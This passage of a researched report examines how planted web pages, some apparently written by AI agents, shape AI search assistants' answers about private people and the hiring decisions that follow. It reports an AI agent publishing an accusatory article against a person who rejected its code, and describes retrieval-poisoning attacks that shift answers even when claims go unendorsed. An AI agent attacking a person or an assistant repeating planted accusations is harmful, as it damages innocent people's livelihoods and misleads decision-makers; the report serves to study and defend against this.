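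The newest models can do the arithmetic when they have the necessary information. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, then asked for a probability. When the reports were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once made their answers worse by almost exactly the error built into that rule. Their answers without the instruction must therefore have been nearly perfect.

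Search results for an applicant's name don't come with those numbers, so the model has to infer whether two posts share an author, and the site's operators may not know either. Even clear information about shared origins may have little effect. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by only 1 point in the scenarios that Zhang, Jiang and Lu wrote.

### Repeating a claim without asserting it

In its answers about Fred Brazeal, ChatGPT repeated the planted accusations but also gave good reasons not to believe them. Repeating an accusation this way can do harm even if the assistant doesn't assert that it's true. SearchGEO would score the equivalent answer about a product as a failed attack, but someone who wants a job applicant rejected may only need to make the recruiter doubt the applicant.

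Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how often a model repeats false information while declining to commit to an answer. He altered names, numbers and statements in passages before giving them to a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop. Of the answers that contained a false detail he had inserted, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the detail and then saying there was not enough information. A test that counted only committed answers would therefore have missed more than half of the repetitions. The rate for a commercial assistant could be quite different, because the model was small and the questions were about famous people and places.

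Assistants often repeat planted claims without expressing any doubt. In Guerra and colleagues' test of data voids, only 27% of the answers that used the planted content expressed doubt about it: 15 of 45 from ChatGPT, 15 of 48 from Perplexity's Sonar Pro and 10 of 56 from Gemini. The assistants might have expressed doubt more often if the planted content had been an accusation.

An assistant's lack of hedging is weak evidence that a claim is sound. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's stated confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) examined the internal activity of 16 models as they read retrieved documents. A simple classifier could tell from this activity whether the documents contradicted each other, but this information did not reliably affect the models' answers, and they still wrote confident answers from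 contradictory documents.

Leaving out every uncorroborated accusation would not be a good solution either, because many true complaints about private individuals have only one witness. A tenant may want to know that someone has accused a landlord of keeping deposits. An assistant can instead say exactly what it found, for example one anonymous post on a complaint site and no court record. Perplexity's phrase "is reported as" is much less informative, because it could describe a newspaper investigation or a single person with a grudge.

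Planted pages can also affect an answer that never endorses their claim. SearchGEO compared the model's answer in each failed attack with its answer to the same question without planted pages. In 183 of 2,973 failed attacks, or 6%, the answer had still moved towards what the attacker wanted by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For citation chains, the share was 15%. If the same thing happens with claims about people, an assistant could omit an accusation and still describe the applicant less favourably. The answer would then give the applicant no specific claim to deny and the recruiter no reason to look for one.

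## Do models favour text written by other models?

An AI agent that attacks someone writes in the style of a language model, and language models also help to find, rank and summarise the pages about that person. If they favour that style, an agent's accusation could have an advantage over a denial that the person wrote by hand. Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

- Search systems rank model-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. This is source bias.
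- Language models tend to choose the option described in model-written text. This is AI–AI bias.
- Language models side with an author because the author is an AI. Scott Shambaugh feared this when he asked whether ChatGPT would "sympathize with a fellow AI".

The first claim holds for some kinds of search system, and the second held for models released in 2023 and 2024. Most of the evidence on the third goes against it. This evidence all comes from material such as scientific passages, product descriptions and literary exercises. None of these studies tested whether models are more likely to treat an accusation as true because a model wrote it.

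### Search rankings

Older search methods rank pages mainly by matching words. A neural retriever turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that these retrievers tended to rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. They thought it happened because model-written text has a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes it easier to match with a question.

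To measure the bias, researchers have a model rewrite every passage in a collection and put both versions in one pool. They run a set of questions and score the same ranking twice. In the first score, only the human-written version of the right passage counts as correct, and in the second, only the model-written version does. The score is NDCG, a standard measure that rises as correct passages move towards the top. Relative Δ is the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average:

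Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_model) ÷ ½(NDCG_human + NDCG_model) × 100%

The value is positive when the retriever favours human-written text and negative when it favours model-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026) omit the ½ from the formula printed in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, but their figures include it.

Xion and Nejdl examined when in a retriever's training the bias appears. Contriever, one of the retrievers they tested, first learns from unlabelled text. At that stage it favoured human-written text on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and passages. The right human-written passage came first for 27.7% of the claims and the right model-written one for 22.7%, a Relative Δ of +19.9. A version trained further on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions and passages that people have marked as relevant or not, favoured model-written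 text. The shares were 24.0% for human-written passages and 31.0% for model-written ones, a Relative Δ of −25.5.

The reversal is smaller than it sounds. SciFact has 300 test claims, so Contriever went from putting 15 more human-written passages in first place to putting 21 more model-written ones there. The reversal was also smaller when Xion and Nejdl scored the top five places instead of just the first, with Relative Δ going from +6.5 to −5.5. An assistant usually reads several results, so the top-five figures are probably more relevant.

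After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and collection that Xion and Nejdl tested favoured model-written text for the top rank. They conclude that this training consistently shifts rankings towards model-written text, but in three of the eight combinations it shifted them towards human-written text, because the retriever had favoured model-written text even more strongly before the training.

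The choice of training text could also produce either bias. Contriever scored +96.4 after training on human-written passages that answer questions people had typed into Google, and −49.7 after training on model-written versions of those passages. As model-written pages spread across the web, search companies that train on them could unintentionally strengthen the bias toward model-written text.

A larger comparison, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained with relevance labels favoured model-written text on every collection. The other eight, which were general-purpose models for comparing texts or had learned without labels, favoured model-written text in some cases and human-written text in others. Search companies reveal little about how they train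 their systems, so an outsider can't tell which group a commercial assistant's search resembles.

Huang and colleagues also propose a cause. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant were more fluent and used more specific words than the rest, and model-written passages differed from human-written ones in the same way. A retriever can learn to reward these features whether or not the passage answers the question. The researchers found a consistent difference between the numbers that retrievers assign to model-written and human-written text, which partly matched the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages. When they removed that component from five retrievers, the average bias fell to between 10% and 67% of its original size.

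A rival explanation in *Perplexity Trap* (2025) is that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Xion and Nejdl found that a retriever gave its higher score to the version it could predict more easily about half the time or less, which is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that more predictable passages scored higher, but the correlation was at most 0.033 in size. Predictability alone seems to explain very little.

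Huang and colleagues tested retrievers on pools that contained a human-written and a model-written version of every text. For the five retrievers with relevance labels, their averages over five collections imply that model-written text held about 55–58% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. A model-written page was therefore roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely to be picked as a human-written one. In the earlier example of a job applicant with 300 genuine pages, source bias would raise the chance that the assistant opens the agent's planted page from 1.7% to about 2%. With three genuine pages, it would make no difference.

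A search for a person's name probably also depends heavily on matching the name. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that some word-matching methods favour human-written text and others favour model-written text. An attacker therefore gains much more by choosing a site that search engines visit often than by having a model write the page.

### When most of the pages are synthetic

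A single page gains little from source bias, but an agent can publish many pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated a web that gradually fills with synthetic articles. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 general questions, then added model-written articles one at a time, up to 20 per question. They ranked the pages with two methods, BM25, which matches words, and another that uses a small language model, and recorded how many of the top ten places the model-written articles took.

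| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of the top ten, word matching | Synthetic share of the top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

Synthetic articles filled more of the top ten than their share of all pages, which is the share they would have had if ranking had ignored who wrote them. But they had other advantages that could explain this. The researchers told the model to write like a search-marketing specialist, gave it several of the Google results to combine, and supplied keywords that would help the article rank. A person with the same material and instructions might have written articles that ranked just as well. Ranking by word matching also put a disproportionate number of synthetic articles in the top ten, which suggests that keywords were at least part of the reason.

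The final answers were right about 68–70% of the time, however many synthetic articles there were. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the sources have changed but the user sees no drop in quality. It is the first stage of what they call Retrieval Collapse. In the second stage, the system also retrieves low-quality or malicious pages.

For that second stage, the researchers added articles in which a model had replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When word matching ranked the articles, these took 14% to 24% of the top ten places. The language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten, and the answers rarely cited the ones that got in.

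This finding is less reassuring for a private individual than for somebody asking a general-knowledge question. The ranking model may have learned some of the right answers in training, and about half of the Google results contained the right answer. A model checking whether an applicant once cheated a landlord would have neither kind of help. The misleading articles may also have ranked badly for another reason, because the model wrote them without the Google results it had used for the other articles. A false accusation that fits the search well could rank higher.

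The simulation also assumes that the search index includes every synthetic page, which is unlikely for articles on a new blog. But 20 articles about a private individual on established sites could easily fill most of the first page of results.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Once a page has reached a model, the model may treat it more favourably because of how it reads. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this, and used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a description written by a person (the shop's text, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia), and language models wrote a second one. The researchers then showed a model both versions as if they described two different items, and asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film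 to buy.

Models might choose the model-written version simply because it is better written. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues gave the same pairs to 13 research assistants, with six working on each type of item, without telling them who had written each description. They count only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded the people's as AI–AI bias. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description.

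| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between how often models and people preferred model-written text is very large for products, moderate for abstracts, and small or absent for films. The product gap is partly due to people disliking the models' sales text. The human percentages are rough because so few people took part, and Laurito and colleagues describe this part of the work as preliminary.

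Some models also tended to choose whichever item came first. Llama 3.1 did so for 73% of the product pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this bias would tend to hide a preference for model-written text rather than create one.

Yu (2025) raised two objections in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. The models weren't told who had written each text, so they may have been reacting to style rather than the author's identity. The human-written texts may also have been less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals often write product descriptions, that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts, and that the human comparison was meant to address differences in quality. They accepted that the result could be a "halo effect", in which a model likes a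 text's style and so prefers the thing it describes.

It makes little difference to an applicant under attack whether a model favours the agent's page because of its style or because of who wrote it. If the applicant's own page is at a disadvantage because it reads like human writing, though, a model can rewrite it in a minute.

These tests can't show how a halo effect would change a model's response to an accusation, because they used only promotional and neutral descriptions. In them, the favoured text made a product or film seem more attractive. A model that favours the style of an accusation might treat the claim as more credible, or might even rate the accused person more highly.

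The results apply more directly when a recruiter asks an assistant to compare two applicants using the applicants' own websites. An applicant who wrote their site by hand could lose to one who used a model, even if they have the same experience and nobody has planted claims about either of them.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

If each model favoured only its own writing, an attack written with Claude would work best on recruiters who use Claude. Laurito and colleagues' experiment can test this, because the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recalculated the results from the public data (21,828 valid choices) and compared how often models chose their own text and other models' text.

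For products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the advantage of a model's own text over other models' text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but could have missed one of two or three. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. The models therefore shared a preference for model-written text, so an attacker would not need to know which assistant the recruiter uses.

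Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI assistants describe brands, and discloses that the question affects its business. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. Their makers have since replaced all of them several times, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests of products, abstracts and films on current models. Newer work on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, has had mixed results. Żatuchin's survey of this work includes a study of 20 models by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who compared answers of equal quality. Eight models favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

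The preference also seems to depend on what the model is asked to do. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin of Google DeepMind asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how relevant passages were to search questions. They used 4,000 question-passage pairs, first with the original passages and then with versions that Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten. The rewritten passages did not get higher ratings, and slightly more of them got low ones, even though the two models came from the same family.

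Balog and colleagues did find a different bias. Gemini gave its highest scores to rankings produced by language models, even though people had scored rankings built from human relevance ratings higher. It seems to have agreed with other models about which passages were relevant, regardless of who had written them.

Żatuchin's survey also cites Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), who found self-preference when models judged style but not when they answered factual questions from retrieved text. Together with the Gemini result, this suggests that the preference mainly affects judgements of appeal, such as product or film recommendations. It may be weak or absent when a recruiter asks a factual question, such as whether an applicant has ever been dismissed for misconduct. It could have more effect when the recruiter asks for a general impression of the applicant.

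### What happens when the model knows who wrote the text

In the experiments described so far, the models weren't told who wrote each text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, added author labels, some of them false. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these. People and models then saw Queneau's version next to GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

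In a second experiment, 14 models each judged stories written by all 14. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's version.

| Judges | No labels | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models, judging GPT-4's text | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, judging each other's text | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

The models showed little preference when the texts were unlabelled, but strongly favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written. People had the same bias to a lesser degree. In the first experiment, all 13 models were more biased than people were on average.

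Queneau is a famous author, so the models may have been responding to his reputation. Haverals and Martin therefore ran two follow-ups, one with labels crediting "an award-winning AI" and "a human", and the other with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The models favoured the text with the human label in both, and the bias was of similar size.

The labels also affected the reasons that models gave. In an exercise in Cockney dialect, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs when the label was correct and in 35 of 39 when it named a human author. One model dismissed GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when the labels were correct, but called it "more natural and less forced" when they were swapped. An assistant could presumably give equally plausible reasons for trusting or distrusting a page about an applicant, so its stated reasons would be poor evidence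 of what had influenced it.

Choosing the better imitation of Cockney is a matter of taste, and models may rely less on the author's identity when they have facts to check. The results also date from 2025 or earlier, since the researchers finished the first experiment in June 2025.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. He asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four documents he had written, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, naming either no author, a person (Sergey or Chen) or an AI assistant (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model rated each combination 152 times.

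| Model | Effect of an AI's name, compared with "Sergey" or no name | Effect of its own family's name, compared with a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 points | −0.04 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 points | −0.10 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 points | +0.05 points |

These average effects are small and differ in direction, but effects on single documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated one document 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but rated another 0.56 points lower. Popov tested only four documents, and exploratory runs suggested that the way a document reached the model also changed the effect. In a second study, with 90 model-written texts, he found some self-preference. The penalty for AI authors may therefore be weaker in current models than in those that judged Queneau, although the two tasks are too different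 for a direct comparison.

### The "fellow AI" worry

To side with an agent as a fellow AI, an assistant would first have to identify the page as AI-written. Models are not good at doing this from the text alone. Żatuchin's survey cites Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models could not consistently recognise even their own writing.

The article about Shambaugh is unusual because it complained that he had rejected an AI's code, which made it fairly obvious that an AI had written it. If the results on literary style carry over to accusations, an assistant that recognised the AI author would rate the article lower. If Popov's results are a better guide, the author's identity would make little difference, and the direction of any effect would be unpredictable. Neither experiment supports the idea that models favour AI authors.

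The article's subject could matter more than its author. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were too favourable towards AI as a field. For example, the models estimated salaries about 10% higher when the researchers replaced an ordinary job title with an AI-related one and kept the other details the same. A model with this bias might slightly favour a complaint that a project had shut AI out, whoever wrote it. But high salary estimates are weak evidence that a model would take sides in a dispute, and the bias would not affect an accusation unrelated to AI, such as one about unpaid rent.

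Most people who are attacked online face a different problem from Shambaugh's, because complaint sites let anyone post anonymously and an agent can sign its posts with any name. The models Haverals and Martin tested chose AI-written text most often when it carried a human's name. An agent posing as a former colleague or tenant would avoid any penalty for being an AI, and might also benefit from any preference models still have for text in their own style.

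## Do the people who ask act on the answer?

No study seems to have measured how many jobs, tenancies or dates people have lost because of planted content in an AI answer. But people do sometimes act on false answers. In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI summary wrongly attributed serious criminal convictions to him. Global News reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly and said it had relied on incorrect information. MacIsaac then sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

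Nobody seems to have planted anything in that case, and MacIsaac is a well-known musician whose complaint made the news. For private individuals, the evidence comes from studies of how people read AI answers on other subjects and from hiring experiments without an assistant.

### How often people open the sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. The participants visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. The table shows how often they took certain actions next.

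| Next action | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Left the browser for at least five seconds | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained when the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The summaries may still not be the cause, since Google might show them mostly for simple questions that need no further reading. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different page. A recruiter has more reason to check the answer than someone looking up trivia, so the 1% figure is probably too low for background checks.

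Whether a recruiter sees a summary also depends on how they word the search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, reports that only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 60% of searches that began with a word like "who" or "what". In March 2025, a recruiter who typed just a name would usually have got only links.

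People rarely open the sources in chat assistants either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants, but they rarely clicked even though their task was to judge accuracy.

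In a larger experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Those who saw citations checked them for only 9.8% of answers, even though hovering over a citation counted as a check. But 42% of them checked at least once, and they gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This suggests that people check when something seems wrong, and a serious accusation might well prompt a recruiter to check.

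A recruiter can catch a claim the assistant made up by opening the cited page, which won't contain it. A planted claim will be on the page, so the recruiter also has to decide whether to trust the site.

### What citations and warnings do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine questions about public affairs. Adding reference links made people trust an AI answer more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues also found that random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. A planted page gives the assistant a real, working link to cite, so a false accusation can gain the credibility of a citation.

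*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), seems to suggest the opposite, because it links citations to less reliance on wrong answers. Both findings could hold if citations help people who open them and reassure people who don't. The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and letting it affect a decision, a distinction most experiments don't make. A recruiter could doubt an accusation, never check it and still choose someone else.

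General warnings do little to change how people use an AI's advice. Blanchard and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI designed to flatter them. A label saying only that it was an AI had no measurable effect. More explicit labels made people rate the AI as less objective, but had limited effect on how far they accepted its advice.

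More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more errors after reading where a particular AI system tended to fail. A note that an accusation comes from one anonymous post might help similarly, but nobody seems to have tested this with claims about people. Li and Aral found that highlighting the parts of an answer the AI was unsure about reduced trust. Trust also fell when the display highlighted both the uncertain and the confident parts, so highlighting could make people doubt true statements too.

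### What employers do with what they find

The best evidence on real hiring decisions is a field experiment by Acquisti and Fong (2016), *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*. In 2013, they sent one job application to each of 4,183 US employers on behalf of four invented men. The CVs were equivalent and did not link to the men's social media profiles, so only an employer who searched for the applicant's name could learn that he was Christian, Muslim, gay or straight.

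From Google and LinkedIn statistics, the researchers estimated that at least 10% of employers searched, and probably about 29%. The gay and straight candidates received interview invitations at almost the same rate, just under 11%. The results for the other two varied by place:

| Employers | Christian candidate invited | Muslim candidate invited |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| In strongly Republican counties | 22.6% | 6.3% |
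| In Democratic counties | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Identified as having viewed the candidate's profile | 54.8% | 32.1% |

The national difference was not statistically significant, but the bias in Republican areas was. The last row covers only about 30 employers per candidate, so it is a rough guide at best.

Employers who never search also dilute the effect of anything online:

change across all employers = share who search × change among those who search

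If 29% of employers searched, the national gap of 1.7 percentage points corresponds to a gap of about 6 points among those who did, or about 17 points if only 10% searched. A planted page could therefore ruin an applicant's chances with every employer who saw it but only modestly reduce the total number of invitations. AI assistants may have increased the share of employers who search by making searches quicker.

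These profiles showed true personal traits, and a later experiment tested unflattering content. Baker, Grimm and Ofek-Shanny (2024), in *To be or not to be on social media*, asked 1,500 members of the public and 500 people with hiring experience to rate invented candidates for a hospitality job from 0 to 10. Each rater saw a CV and a table of information supposedly collected from social media. The table below shows how many points lower other candidates scored than those whose content was pleasant and ordinary.

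| What the rater saw | General public | People with hiring experience |
|---|---|---|
| Unappealing content | −1.94 | −1.65 |
| No social media account found | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Signs of mental health problems | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| A recent two-year employment gap | −0.29 | −0.32 |

The unappealing content was mild: an interest in gaming, a few complaints, bad grammar and occasional rudeness. It still lowered candidates' ratings about as much as having nine fewer years of experience. An accusation of fraud might lower ratings more if the rater believed it, but the raters had no particular reason to doubt this content, which seemed to come from the candidates themselves. They also saw it without having to search for it.

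Baker and colleagues also included candidates whose social media revealed an employment gap that their CVs hid. Raters scored them no lower than candidates who had disclosed the gap. The raters may have forgiven the lie, or they may not have compared the social media with the CVs. If they didn't compare them, recruiters might also miss contradictions between an accusation and an applicant's CV.

TechRound reports that 34% of people in the Cloaked survey said they had lost interest in someone after looking them up online, and that nearly one in five active job seekers believed their digital footprint had kept them from getting a job. Neither figure shows whether the information was true, and job seekers can rarely know why an employer rejected them.

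### Rejecting someone without believing the accusation

A recruiter can reject an applicant over an accusation that is probably false. In the earlier example, one report raised the chance that an applicant had committed fraud from 1% to 5%. Suppose that hiring a fraudster would cost the company $50,000, and that the next-best applicant is worth $1,000 less to the company and has the usual 1% risk. The accused applicant's extra four percentage points of risk have an expected cost of $2,000, so if the recruiter can't investigate, it makes financial sense to choose the other person, even though the accused applicant is 95% likely to be innocent.

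A landlord with several suitable applicants is in the same position. The more evenly matched the applicants are, the less suspicion it takes to change the decision. Warnings that lower trust in a claim without removing all suspicion of the applicant may therefore not prevent a rejection.

### When the recruiter sees only a score

A recruiter can question the claims in an assistant's written answer, but automated screening software may pass on only a score or a ranking, as the Atlas browser did when it ranked SPLX's invented job candidates. No study seems to have measured how much a screening model lowers an applicant's score when it finds an accusation online.

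A recruiter might use software to rank 200 job applicants and look only at the top ten. The software would have ranked one applicant eighth, but it finds an accusation, rates it as doubtful and deducts a few points, which moves the applicant to fifteenth. The recruiter never sees the file, so nobody who could check the accusation learns about it or the rating. In SearchGEO's tests on products, planted pages sometimes moved an answer in the attacker's direction even when the model did not endorse their claim, which suggests that such a shift is possible.

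If ten employers use the same screening system, all ten could also reject the applicant because of the same mistake, whereas one or two of ten recruiters reading about the applicant separately might check the source. But an employer could stop such a system from searching the web or have it record every page it used. It would be much harder to monitor what individual recruiters ask a chatbot.

### Why nobody corrects the mistake

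The person concerned seldom finds out. MacIsaac found out only because the First Nation confronted him with the summary, according to the Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac* (2025). Recruiters rarely give a reason for rejecting an applicant, and often don't reply at all. About 69% of the applications that Acquisti and Fong sent received no response, so an applicant can infer almost nothing from silence.

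Even formal background checks can remain hidden from the applicant. In *Applicant alleges Lowe's pulled his offer over an unseen background check*, Romero (2026) describes a man who says he lost a job offer because of a screening report he never saw. This is one side's allegation, and it concerns a conventional check, for which the law may require notice. If an employer informally asks a chatbot about an applicant, there may be no report for the applicant to request.

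An applicant who suspects a problem can ask an assistant about themselves, but answers vary between users and from one attempt to the next. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 recruiters read the accusation. If every answer has the same independent 20% chance of including it, an applicant who asks once probably won't see it. Asking three times gives them a 49% chance of seeing it, and they would need to ask 11 times for the chance to exceed 90%. Repeated answers to the same account are probably more alike than this assumes, so applicants might need more attempts or a different account.

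Recruiters have little reason to report an error and usually no way to discover one, because if they reject the applicant, they never learn whether the accusation was true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such feedback. People answered difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

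When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one with a record of being wrong. Without feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, no less often than one that was always right (38%). The AI was deliberately misleading and the questions were hard, so these percentages don't apply directly to recruiters. But a recruiter who rejects everyone an assistant warns about gets no feedback on those warnings, and could keep trusting the assistant for years.

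### What a careful reader can do

Ordinary search results misled people long before assistants existed. Complaint-site posts could reach the first page of results, where a recruiter could read an accusation in a headline without opening the post. Even when the results page had no AI Overview, people in the browsing study clicked a result on only 15% of visits.

Studies differ on whether people trust AI more than other sources. Li and Aral's participants trusted the same information slightly less when they thought an AI had produced it than when it appeared as ordinary search results. But in one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

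An assistant can also be more helpful than a page of links. ChatGPT's answer about the invented Fred Brazeal included a warning that no reliable outlet supported the claims about him, which a list of search results would not have included. A careful recruiter can ask the assistant who published an accusation, whether anyone else has independently confirmed it, and what shows that the page is about the right person, then open the page to check.

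Arguing with the assistant about whether the accusation is true is less promising. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI persuaded people more than a bare statement of its answer, and that true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their position. A recruiter is unlikely to have that confidence, because they usually know nothing about a stranger's past.

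The applicant does, so the most useful check may be to ask them. In the example with the $50,000 risk, a phone call costing $50 of the recruiter's time would be worth making if it had more than a 5% chance of clearing the applicant, which would save the $1,000 difference between the candidates. Some accusations are hard to disprove, and a dishonest applicant will deny a true one. But the applicant also learns from the call that the page exists. When the First Nation confronted MacIsaac, he still lost his December concert, but he was able to challenge the error and received a public apology.

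## Can the person have the content removed?

An applicant might learn about an accusation when a recruiter phones to ask about it. The applicant can then try four remedies, but none removes every trace of the accusation.

| Remedy | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion at the source | The page goes offline | Copies on other sites |
| Delisting | A search on the person's name no longer shows the page | The page, and its place in other searches |
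| Demotion | The page moves down the search results | The page, for anyone who reads far enough |
| Suppression in an assistant | One company's assistant stops repeating the information | The page, the search results and every other assistant |

The applicant's options for removal depend largely on where they live. European law gives people a right to delisting, while people in the United States rely mostly on companies' own policies.

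### Getting the page deleted

Deletion is the most complete remedy, but it depends on whoever controls the page. Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing* advises asking the site's webmaster. That may work with a forum or a newspaper, but it is less likely to work with a complaint site that sells removals or a blog run by an anonymous person's AI agent.

According to Search Engine Journal, most reputable news outlets have a process for correcting factual errors. Some also update, anonymise or withdraw old stories about private people, and the Boston Globe and Cleveland.com run formal programmes for this. These programmes mainly help people whose stories are out of date, for example because prosecutors dropped the charges. Someone named on a planted page seldom has an editor they can ask to correct or remove it.

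Even a cooperative site may remove content too late. In August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely said a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other sites, where it stayed online. She sued, and a court awarded her €7,000. A second court overturned the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a third asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the law.

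In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), the Court ruled against the company, finding that it was a "controller" of the woman's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (CJEU, *Data protection*, 2025). An online marketplace must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them. It must check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and normally refuse the advertisement otherwise. It must also take technical measures against copying. The rule that shields hosts from liability for their users' content does not exempt it from these duties.

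In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, Woods (2025) points out that the Court relied on features that many other sites share, such as anonymous posting and terms that let the site reuse what people post. The judgment could therefore apply beyond marketplaces, but it is unclear how many of these features a site must have for it to apply. Woods also notes that a site is not automatically liable when someone copies its content, and that British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

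The duty to check before publication covers only sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion and sex life. Many of the complaint-site posts that Bhalerao and McCoy read were about affairs or alleged sex work, so they would probably qualify. A claim does not have to be true to count. An accusation of unpaid rent would not qualify. A European court would also struggle to enforce the ruling against an anonymous site abroad. And if sites have to check who is posting, people may find it harder to post true warnings anonymously.

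Once a page is gone, Google eventually drops it from search results, and people can ask Google to refresh an outdated result sooner. Google's AI answers used to lag by a few days, but Search Engine Roundtable reports that one consultant's tests found no remaining delay. Other services may be slower. Chen and colleagues describe incidents in which AI services still showed profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the original posts had been deleted. They reported the problem to the platforms concerned. Some never replied, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

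### What search engines must do in Europe

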